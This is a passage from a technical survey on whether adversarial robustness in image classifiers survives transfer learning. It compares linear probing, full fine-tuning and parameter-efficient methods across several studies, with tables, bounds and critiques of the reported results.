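Shafahi and colleagues looked for the part of a network that makes it robust. They took two adversarially trained Wide-ResNets (ResNets with wider layers), one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, and divided each into 17 blocks. In each run they reset the last k blocks to random weights and retrained them on clean images, while the earlier blocks stayed frozen. Then they attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. Before retraining, the CIFAR-10 network had 45.84% accuracy under this attack, and the CIFAR-100 network had 22.76%.

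Retraining only the final layer and the normalization just before it raised robust accuracy slightly. Robust accuracy held up when only the last few blocks were retrained, but dropped suddenly as retraining extended to earlier blocks. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a network's robustness comes mainly from its features, and that the layers on top can use those features without training on adversarial images.

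This experiment retrained the network on its original dataset rather than on a new task, so the frozen features already suited the classes. *CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) repeated it with transfers from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to the house numbers of SVHN, attacking with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. Retraining only the head gave poor clean accuracy, which also limited robust accuracy, since an image misclassified before the attack counts as an error there too. Retraining a few more blocks raised both. Beyond that, clean accuracy kept rising while robust accuracy quickly fell to almost zero. On a new task, retraining a few blocks along with the head may therefore give the most robust model.

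### What a frozen backbone keeps

Shafahi and colleagues also trained new heads on frozen robust backbones, using only clean images. The table gives their results under 20-step PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR backbones and 5/255 for the ImageNet one. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

| Source | New task | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Share surviving |
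|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | Same half | 64.96 | 25.16 | 39% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | Other half | 58.48 | 15.86 | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.05 | 17.70 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.59 | 11.63 | 28% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.33 | 22.66 | 26% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.88 | 15.21 | 22% |

With standard backbones, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%, so practically all the robustness in the table comes from the robust backbones. Adversarial training on the new task still produces much higher robust accuracy. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images scored 53.11% at 5/255, and one trained on CIFAR-100 scored 29.54%. But the transferred models had considerably better clean accuracy than these adversarially trained ones.

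Shafahi and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 model keeps most of its backbone's roughly 27% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. This comparison overstates how well robustness transfers, because choosing among 10 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. About 46% of the network's correct answers survived the attack on ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 59.05%, compared with only 26% on CIFAR-10.

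Shafahi and colleagues also concluded that robustness transfers better between similar datasets. The CIFAR-100 split partly supports this, with 25.16% on the familiar classes and 15.86% on the unfamiliar ones, but the familiar classes aren't a new task. In the five transfers to new classes, between 22% and 28% of the robustness survives, whether the source is the other half of the same dataset or ImageNet.

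The transferred models averaged 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy across the two CIFAR-100 halves, compared with 59.87% and 22.76% for a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes. These results are close, but the transferred models had an easier task because each chose among 50 classes instead of 100.

A frozen backbone is most useful when labelled images are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class and compared training a head on clean images, with the backbone frozen, to adversarial fine-tuning of the same robust ImageNet model. With very few images, the frozen backbone gave higher clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust but took about three times as much computation.

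### A false gain from extra layers

A single linear layer on the frozen ImageNet backbone reached only 88.84% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-100 training images, so Shafahi and colleagues tried heads with one or more hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each. One hidden layer was enough to fit the training set perfectly, but clean test accuracy didn't improve.

Adding hidden layers improved robust accuracy under PGD, even on a standard backbone, which has no robustness to pass on. The standard backbone's robust accuracy rose from 0.00% with no hidden layer to 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the overconfident network had left PGD with vanishing gradients, a failure that Croce and Hein later analyzed. When they switched to the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, whose loss avoids this problem, the standard backbone's robust accuracy fell back to 0.00%, while the robust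 backbone kept its robustness however many layers they added.

The same suspicion should apply to any low robust accuracy after clean training, since clean training pushes a network towards confident predictions. Most of the figures in this section come from PGD alone, and AutoAttack would probably lower them.

### Six ways to adapt a robust transformer

Hua and colleagues ran the comparison on two robust transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, both adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255. They adapted each model on clean images in six ways, then attacked the adapted models with ten-step PGD at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used in pretraining. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

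| Parts updated | Swin, Caltech-256 | ViT, Caltech-256 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only (linear probing) | 85.01 / 47.10 | 82.85 / 32.72 | 90.33 / 21.91 | 89.57 / 19.87 |
| Head and visual prompts | 86.61 / 11.50 | 85.27 / 8.96 | 98.39 / 14.62 | 97.51 / 10.22 |
| Head and adapters | 87.35 / 3.90 | 85.59 / 9.65 | 98.68 / 4.26 | 97.65 / 8.15 |
| Head and LoRA | 87.24 / 1.49 | 84.85 / 6.49 | 98.49 / 13.51 | 97.80 / 21.58 |
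| Head and bias terms | 88.49 / 0.79 | 86.66 / 4.09 | 98.80 / 7.06 | 97.95 / 9.35 |
| Whole network | 87.89 / 0.16 | 80.02 / 6.41 | 98.66 / 0.92 | 97.58 / 9.57 |

On Caltech-256, linear probing keeps at least 23 points more robust accuracy than any other method, and nearly 36 points more with Swin. Its clean accuracy is close to that of full fine-tuning, 2.9 points lower with Swin and 2.8 points higher with ViT.

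Linear probing's robustness advantage mostly disappears on CIFAR-10. It leads by 7 points with Swin but trails LoRA slightly with ViT, and its clean accuracy is about 8 points lower in both cases. Hua and colleagues attribute this to frozen ImageNet features that don't fit CIFAR-10 well, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found when they retrained only the head.

The number of weights a method updates poorly predicts how much robustness is lost. Bias terms are a tiny fraction of a transformer's parameters, yet training them alongside the head cut Swin's robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 47.10% to 0.79%. Small changes in every layer can apparently reduce robustness as much as retraining all the weights.

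### Inherited and newly trained robustness

Hua and colleagues compared these results with adversarial fine-tuning of the same backbones. If $R_{\text{std}}$ is the robust accuracy after standard fine-tuning and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, the newly trained share is

$$\frac{R_{\text{adv}}-R_{\text{std}}}{R_{\text{adv}}}$$

For Swin on Caltech-256, standard linear probing reached 47.10% robust accuracy and adversarial linear probing reached 54.47%, so adversarial training on the new task accounts for only about 13% of the latter figure. That share is 78% for visual prompt tuning and 99% for full fine-tuning, where robust accuracy was 0.16% with standard training and 49.13% with adversarial training.

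The 13% comes from the most favourable of the four combinations of backbone and dataset. The same formula gives 32% for linear probing with ViT on Caltech-256, and 41% and 45% for the two backbones on CIFAR-10. A linear probe inherits most of its robustness in all four cases, but by a much smaller margin in these three.

The 99% also understates how much robust pretraining contributes when the whole network trains adversarially. The formula leaves pretraining only 1% because it counts only the robustness that survives clean training. Adversarial fine-tuning can preserve or build on robust features that clean training would have ruined, and the subtraction credits all of that to the fine-tuning. When Hua and colleagues ran the same adversarial full fine-tuning from a standard Swin, it reached 34.77%, more than 14 points below the robust Swin.

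### When linear probing keeps less

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) mainly proves bounds on the robustness of linear probes, but it also compares linear probing, full fine-tuning, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Training the head first should reduce damage to the backbone, because a random head sends misleading gradients into it at the start of full fine-tuning.

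The experiments used two adversarially trained Wide-ResNets, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, which contains photographs of six kinds of scene. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Backbone and new task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
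| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

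Linear probing keeps the most robustness on all three tasks when the backbone is pretrained on CIFAR-100, but the least when it is pretrained on ImageNet, where it keeps none on Fashion-MNIST. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning beats full fine-tuning alone in four of the six rows, one of them by only 0.1 points, so fitting the head first does not reliably preserve more robustness.

In the table, Nern and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-100 networks at 8/255 but the ImageNet networks at only 1/255. They chose the smaller value because enlarging small images produces constant blocks of pixels. The 38.4% after full fine-tuning from ImageNet is therefore not evidence that ImageNet backbones keep their robustness better than CIFAR ones.

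Enlarging the images probably explains much of linear probing's failure in the lower half. Linear probing fails on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are enlarged from about 30 pixels across to 256, but does fine on the Intel photographs, which start out larger. When Nern and colleagues repeated linear probing on CIFAR-10 at 128 × 128 pixels, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. That robust accuracy is higher than either kind of full fine-tuning reached at 256 × 256.

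The 15.8% is even more surprising because Shafahi and colleagues' frozen ImageNet backbone scored 22.66% on CIFAR-10 against an attack budget five times as large. The two groups used different networks, but where the attack is applied may matter more. Nern and colleagues appear to attack the image after enlarging it, which lets the attacker change all 64 copies of each original pixel separately. If an attacker can change only the original 32 × 32 image, all 64 copies change together. Hua and colleagues put the enlargement inside the model because, they argue, a real attacker has no access to the processed image.

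Another problem is that ordinary networks can also have some robustness at budgets as small as 1/255. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it scored 57.33% under ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.5 (apparently half a brightness level). A ResNet-18 fully fine-tuned from standard ImageNet weights scored 1.34%. Robust pretraining therefore probably accounts for much of the 38.4% that Nern and colleagues measured, but they didn't test a standard backbone for comparison, which would have shown how much.

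### Robustness over the course of training

All of these experiments attack the finished model. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) attacked models repeatedly during training, as often as every 50 steps at the start, using 15-step PGD at 1/255. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods on five datasets. Every model started from the same ViT-Base, pretrained without adversarial training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 21,843 classes. The study therefore does not directly measure inherited robustness, and Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained backbones to future work.

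With all seven methods, robust accuracy rose at first, peaked and then declined. On Caltech-256 it reached about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end of training, while clean accuracy for several methods climbed to roughly 90% within 1,000 steps. The early rise is unsurprising, since a randomly initialized head gets nearly every image wrong with or without an attack. Clean accuracy didn't fall during the later decline, so the model was still learning to classify the new images, but in ways that an attacker could exploit.

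Linear probing did badly in Li and colleagues' study, which scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.06, against 0.21 for training the bias terms. In Hua and colleagues' experiments on robust backbones, linear probing usually kept more robustness than training the bias terms. The contrast suggests that freezing a backbone preserves robustness only if the backbone was already robust.

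Li and colleagues offer a small model of the decline. An image has $d$ fragile features, each only weakly related to the label with strength η, and fine-tuning changes $k$ weights. They calculate that 99% clean accuracy requires

$$\eta \ \ge\ \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

so that changing more weights lets the classifier get by on weaker, more fragile features. The algebra has a flaw. It treats the $k$ changed weights as if they read new, independent features, when in the model they read features already in use. If all $d$ weights change, the model's fine-tuning simply doubles every one of them, and doubling every weight can't change a linear classifier's answers. The formula nevertheless says that the requirement on η gets easier. The idea that clean training accumulates fragile features remains plausible, but this calculation doesn't support it.

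### Why full fine-tuning overwrites robust features

Like ordinary training from scratch, standard fine-tuning rewards the network for using any feature that helps predict the labels, including fragile ones, but not for staying robust.

Take a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a robust model whose score is $s(x)$. Suppose training can add a fragile feature $f(x)$ with weight $v$, starting from zero. For the usual logistic loss, the slope of the average loss at that point is

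$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y(s(x)+v f(x))}\big)\Big]\bigg|_{v=0} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y f(x)}{1+e^{\,y s(x)}}\right]$$

The denominator is huge for images that the model already classifies confidently, so the slope depends mostly on the other images. If $f$ tends to agree with the label on those, the slope is negative and gradient descent increases $v$. Under adversarial training, the attacker could change the image so that $f$ points to the wrong class. The slope would then be positive, and gradient descent would not increase $v$.

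A linear probe can use the fragile feature $f$ only if the frozen backbone already supplies it, and adversarial pretraining discourages such features. Full fine-tuning can change the filters until they detect $f$. This reduces the loss most when robust features alone classify many images poorly. With Swin on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 90.33% with frozen features and 98.66% after full fine-tuning, so fragile features have considerable room to reduce the loss. Clean accuracy can rise while robustness nearly disappears. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 with a feature-distance penalty too weak to preserve its robust features, clean accuracy was 89.07% and robust accuracy 0.61%, compared with 72.05% and 17.70% for the frozen backbone.

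Nern and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring how far an attack could move an image's features on average. For the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, this distance grew from 0.98 to 8.93 during full fine-tuning, and robust accuracy fell to 3.9%. For the ImageNet backbone on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the distance shrank from 15.7 to 12.6, and robust accuracy was higher than with linear probing. Full fine-tuning can therefore stabilize features that are unstable on the new images, as well as destabilize stable ones. The distances are only a rough guide, since fine-tuning can also change the overall scale of the features.

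Standard backbones show the reverse pattern. On all seven datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested, full fine-tuning of a standard ResNet-18 gave higher robust accuracy than training the head alone, for example 15.70% against 3.38% on Pets. Changing the pretrained features helps when they are fragile. But the fully fine-tuned network was still less robust than one trained from random weights, which reached 40.23% robust accuracy on Pets, and attack patterns computed on the original ImageNet network still fooled it. Clean training had kept many of the fragile features because they were still useful.

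"Overwriting" may overstate what fine-tuning does to a robust backbone. Fine-tuning could ruin robust accuracy merely by adding fragile features beside the robust ones, because an attacker needs just one weakness to cause a wrong answer. Training a new head adversarially on the frozen, fine-tuned backbone would help to show whether the robust features were erased. If robust accuracy recovered, they would still be there.

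## Can the robustness that transfers be predicted in advance?

For linear probing, one can partly predict robustness by measuring, before training a head, how far an attack moves the frozen backbone's features on images from the new task. In the published tests, a very large movement usually went with a large loss of robust accuracy. The measurement is too crude to predict the robust accuracy itself, and it doesn't work for full fine-tuning, which changes the features. For adversarial training on the new task, two clean accuracies provide a different hint. Accuracies below are robust accuracies unless labelled as clean.

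### How feature shifts limit the loss

Nern and colleagues start from the fact that an attacker can influence a linear head only through the features. Write $h(x)$ for the backbone's features and $W$ for the head's weights, with one row $w_k$ for each class, so that class $k$ gets the score $w_k\cdot h(x)$. The adversarial sensitivity score is the average, over $n$ images, of the largest shift in features that an attack within the budget ε can cause:

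$$\mathrm{AS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon}\ \lVert h(x_i+\delta)-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Their Theorem 1 uses this score to limit the damage an attack does to the loss. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over the choice of images,

$$L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}}\ \le\ C_1\,\lVert W\rVert\cdot\mathrm{AS}\ +\ C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{clean}}$ are the expected losses with and without the attack. $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the length of the longest row of $W$.

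To prove the bound, suppose an attack shifts an image's features by a distance $s$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, class $k$'s score moves by at most $\lVert w_k\rVert s$, so no score moves by more than $t=\lVert W\rVert s$. At worst, the correct score falls by $t$ and the wrong ones rise by $t$, which adds at most $2t$ to the cross-entropy. Averaging over the images gives the first term. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, this term is only 1.4% of $C_2$.

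Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, prove a similar bound using the angle between clean and attacked features instead of the distance. They replace the sensitivity score with an adversarial contrastive loss, which is low when an attack barely changes the direction of an image's features and other images' features point in different directions. They use the bound to design a defence, not to predict robustness.

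### When an attack cannot flip a prediction

Theorem 2 concerns a single image that the classifier assigns to class $y$. No attack within the budget can change that answer if

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon}\lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert_2\ <\ \min_{j\neq y}\ \frac{(w_y-w_j)\cdot h(x)}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2}$$

This is the margin condition that explained why linear probing does poorly against perturbation budgets larger than the one used in pretraining. The right-hand side is the margin by which class $y$ outscores each other class, divided by how sensitive that margin is to the features.

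This holds because the lead after the attack equals the original lead plus $(w_y-w_j)\cdot(h(x+\delta)-h(x))$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the added term is at least $-\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert$ times the feature shift, so the lead stays positive if the shift is smaller than the ratio above.

Suppose "cat" scores 4 points higher than "dog" and the difference between their weight rows has length 2. Changing the prediction to "dog" then takes a feature shift larger than 4/2 = 2. A shift of 1.5 in the worst direction reduces the lead by 3, to 1. If a third class, "fox", scores 5 points below "cat" and their weight difference has length 4, any shift larger than 5/4 = 1.25 in the worst direction changes the prediction to "fox". An attacker therefore needs a smaller shift to reach "fox" than "dog", even though "fox" has the lower score.

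### How tight the bounds are

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on the two robust Wide-ResNets from their fine-tuning comparison. They attacked the CIFAR-100 backbone at ℓ∞ 8/255 and the ImageNet one at 1/255. They then divided the measured rise in loss by $C_1\lVert W\rVert$, which according to Theorem 1 should never exceed the sensitivity score.

| Backbone and new task | Rise in loss, divided by $C_1\lVert W\rVert$ | Sensitivity score | Images meeting Theorem 2's condition | Robust accuracy |
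|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 56.2% | 85.3% |

Theorem 1 holds in every row, but its bound is 12 to 55 times the actual rise in loss. The bound is loosest on Intel Image with the ImageNet backbone, where robustness transferred best. There the longest weight row has length 1.4, so the theorem allows the loss to rise by up to 2 × 1.4 × 2.75, or 7.7, but it rose by only 0.14. The model classified 85.3% of the attacked images correctly, yet the bound doesn't rule out that it would do no better than guessing, which gives a loss of about 1.8 with six classes.

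Some slack is unavoidable because the attack that moves the features furthest usually isn't the one that harms the classifier most. Much of the movement can be in directions that the head ignores.

Theorem 2 is more informative. Every image that met its condition kept its predicted class under attack, but many robust images didn't meet it. In a second table for the CIFAR-100 backbone, 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1% of images meet the condition, so the Fashion-MNIST figure in particular is unstable.

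Nern and colleagues also suggest that most images meeting the condition can withstand twice the budget. Their evidence is that robust accuracy at 16/255 (18.4%, 28.5% and 31.4% on the three tasks) exceeds the share of images that met the condition at 8/255. This is suggestive, but they didn't check whether the images that met the condition were the ones still classified correctly at 16/255.

Nern and colleagues estimated the largest feature shift with 20 steps of PGD, which can underestimate it, so none of these numbers is a guarantee. Certifying a prediction with Theorem 2 would require a proven upper limit on the shift.

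### Smaller weights

Theorem 1 suggests that the loss should rise less under attack when the head has smaller weights. Nern and colleagues tested this by adding an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, the largest row norm of the head's weight matrix fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. With the ImageNet backbone, the rise in loss fell from 4.14 to 3.57 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4 to 7.3 on Fashion-MNIST, but stayed at 0.14 on Intel Image.

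The rise in loss can shrink without robust accuracy improving. Halving every weight in a linear head halves all the scores, which can shrink the rise in loss but leaves the highest-scoring class the same for every image, attacked or not. Theorem 2's margin doesn't change either, because its numerator and denominator both halve. The penalty may also have pushed the head towards more robust features, but the regularization results include only losses and weight norms, which aren't enough to tell whether it did.

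### How well the score ranks tasks

One can compute the sensitivity score from unlabelled images, without a trained head. Nern and colleagues propose comparing the score on the downstream images with the backbone's score on its pretraining data. If the two are similarly small, robustness should transfer through linear probing, and if the downstream score is much higher, it probably won't.

This works well for the ImageNet backbone. The score is 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The relative rise in loss (the rise divided by the clean loss) increases in the same order: 0.19, 0.57, 18.8 and 26.1.

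The results for the CIFAR-100 backbone fit the score less well. CIFAR-10 has a slightly lower score than Intel Image, 0.98 against 1.05, but a larger relative rise in loss, 0.90 against 0.76. The difference in scores is probably too small to matter, since the same backbone scores 1.0 on CIFAR-100 in one experiment and 0.835 in another. Fashion-MNIST is a more serious exception. It has twice the score of CIFAR-10 and the largest relative rise in loss, 1.8, yet about 67% of its correct answers stay correct under attack, compared with 60% on CIFAR-10. For this backbone, the score ranked the losses better than the accuracies.

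The score also tracked gradual changes in the images. When Nern and colleagues added increasingly strong noise to CIFAR-100, the score rose from 0.835 to 0.949 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 40.9%. With increasing zoom blur, the score reached 1.195 and robust accuracy fell to 35.5%.

It is hard to say how high a score is too high. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to only 128 × 128 pixels had greatly improved the ImageNet backbone's robust accuracy, but it lowered the backbone's score only from 15.7 to 12.7, still ten times its score on ImageNet. At 64 × 64, the score fell to 8.2, but robust accuracy also fell, from 57% to 48%, because clean accuracy had dropped to 64%. In these experiments, transfer was good when the score was about twice the pretraining score, but ranged from fair to almost none when it was ten times the pretraining score.

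The score's definition doesn't include the labels, so the score can't distinguish between two tasks that use the same images. In a regression experiment on drawings of simple shapes, an adversarially trained backbone scored 2.29 on every task, but the normalized rise in error under attack was 0.10 for predicting a shape's size and 0.02 for predicting its position. The score also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes the score ten times larger, so using the raw score to choose between backbones is risky.

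The score is therefore most useful as an early warning before anyone has labelled data for the new task. Once labels are available, training a linear head and attacking it takes little more work and measures robust accuracy directly. Nern and colleagues found no relationship between the score before transfer and robustness after full fine-tuning. They suggest that a high score may indicate when full fine-tuning will preserve more robustness than linear probing, as it did for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with the ImageNet backbone. This suggestion rests on only those two cases, both at a budget of 1/255.

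Robust accuracy on ImageNet may be a better guide for choosing between backbones. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked eight ResNet-50 backbones, seven pretrained without labels and one with labels. In the published averages, the share of accuracy that a backbone lost under attack on ImageNet correlates at about 0.94 with the share it lost under attack on other datasets after linear probing. None of the eight was adversarially trained, so this correlation may not hold among robust models.

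### A clue from clean accuracy

Hua and colleagues wanted to predict when adversarial linear probing would be more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. They reasoned that a frozen robust backbone passes on its robustness only if its features suit the new task, and that ordinary clean accuracy can reveal whether they do. They compared two ratios:

$$\text{transferred accuracy}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{std}})-\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{std}})}{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{std}})}\qquad \text{transferred robustness}=\frac{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{adv}})-\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adv}})}{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adv}})}$$

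LP is linear probing and FT is full fine-tuning, trained on clean images (std) or attacked ones (adv). Acc is clean accuracy and rob is robust accuracy. Across 51 models on five datasets, the two ratios had a correlation of 0.896. Their results for two robust transformers show the pattern:

| Backbone and dataset | Transferred accuracy | Transferred robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, Caltech-256 | +3.5% | +31.5% |
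| Swin, Caltech-256 | −3.3% | +10.9% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | −8.2% | −30.6% |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | −8.4% | −36.9% |

A practitioner with a robust backbone can thus start by running linear probing and full fine-tuning on clean images, which takes far less compute than adversarial training. If the probe's clean accuracy is close to that of full fine-tuning or above it, adversarial linear probing is worth trying. If it is 8% behind, the backbone itself probably needs adversarial fine-tuning.

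The correlation of 0.896 makes this relationship look more reliable than it is. Hua and colleagues plotted every pairing of a probed model with a fine-tuned one, so five fine-tuned and six probed models on CIFAR-10 produced 30 points that aren't independent. They also used the same training settings for the clean and adversarial versions of each model, so a poor learning rate would lower both ratios and create some correlation by itself. With only five datasets, the sign of the correlation is more trustworthy than its size.

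The rule also applies only when the model is adversarially trained on the new task. In Nern and colleagues' transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, linear probing on clean images gave 25% lower clean accuracy than full fine-tuning but much higher robust accuracy.

### Transformers that learn a new task from examples

Separately, theorists have studied whether adversarial pretraining can guarantee robustness on unseen tasks. Xing and colleagues gave one answer for a frozen backbone with purified neurons. Two newer papers study in-context learning, in which a transformer's input contains labelled examples of a new task followed by an unlabelled query. The transformer classifies the query without any change to its weights. The attacker can alter only the query, not the examples.

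*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyzes a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, which normally makes attention weights positive and sum to one. Each task has two classes and a mixture of strong features and weak ones that are predictive but small enough for an attacker to reverse.

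One of their synthetic tests shows the mechanism with 10 strong features of average size 1.0 and 90 weak ones of average size 0.1, each of which the attacker can change by 0.2. After standard pretraining, the transformer weights all the features equally. The evidence for the correct class is 10 × 1.0 + 90 × 0.1 = 19, and the attacker can subtract 100 × 0.2 = 20, which flips the answer. After adversarial pretraining, the transformer weights each feature roughly by its strength in the examples. The evidence becomes 10 × 1.0² + 90 × 0.1² = 10.9, and the attacker can subtract only 0.2 × (10 × 1.0 + 90 × 0.1) = 3.8. In the experiment, robust accuracy was 0% for the standard transformer and 95% for the adversarially trained one.

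More generally, if strong features are $R$ times as large as weak ones, the standard transformer fails once weak features outnumber strong ones by about $R$ to 1, while the adversarially trained one works until the ratio reaches about $R^2$ to 1. With far more weak features than that, the best single-layer transformer under adversarial training outputs zero for every input, even though robust classifiers for those tasks exist.

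On pairs of classes from real datasets, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% on MNIST but only from 21% to 34% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, though the perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels per pixel, was severe.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extended the result to many layers and to features of any size. An input with label $y=\pm1$ is $x=y\,U a$, where $a$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each task has its own random rotation $U$, while μ and Σ are the same for all tasks. Against an ℓ2 attack too small to cancel the mean, the best possible classifier for a task weights the unrotated features by

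$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the faint feature is so consistent. An attack of length 0.51 makes τ equal to 1, and the weights become 0.5 and 0.1.

Each extra layer lets the transformer multiply μ by Σ once more, and with enough layers it can build the ideal weights from these products. The number of layers that suffices is the number of different variances among the directions that carry signal. After adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks, with $N$ examples of the new task in the input, the theorem gives

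$$\text{robust error}-\text{lowest possible robust error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

Standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap however large $T$ and $N$ become, unless all the signal directions have the same variance. Robustness can still lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Getting within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error takes only one example without an attack, but on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples under attack, where $d$ is the number of features.

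Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes held out from pretraining. The transformers received 512 numbers summarizing each image instead of its pixels, and the attacker changed those numbers directly. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

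These models are very different from robust ImageNet backbones. A robust ResNet-50 or Swin learns one task with 1,000 classes instead of thousands of two-class tasks, and it processes one image at a time, so it can't take labelled examples as input. Real tasks also differ by more than a rotation of the same Gaussian distribution. House numbers and bird photographs, for example, have different means and covariances, a case Kumano leaves to future work.

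## How can robustness be kept without adversarial training on the new task?

A robust backbone can keep much of its robust accuracy when trained on clean images if the training limits changes to its features. The best-tested way is to freeze the early layers and restrict how strongly the retrained layers can amplify a change in their input. This still gives much lower robust accuracy than adversarial training on the new task. Robust accuracies below are measured under PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

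### Penalizing changes to the features

Full fine-tuning on clean images removes most of a backbone's robustness. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues adapted Learning without Forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing what it learned on an old one. They minimize

$$L\big(w\cdot z_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\lVert z_\theta(x)-z_0(x)\rVert_2$$

where $w$ is the new head, $z_\theta(x)$ is the current backbone's features and $z_0(x)$ is the original robust backbone's features for the same clean image. With λ at zero this is ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large λ nearly freezes the features.

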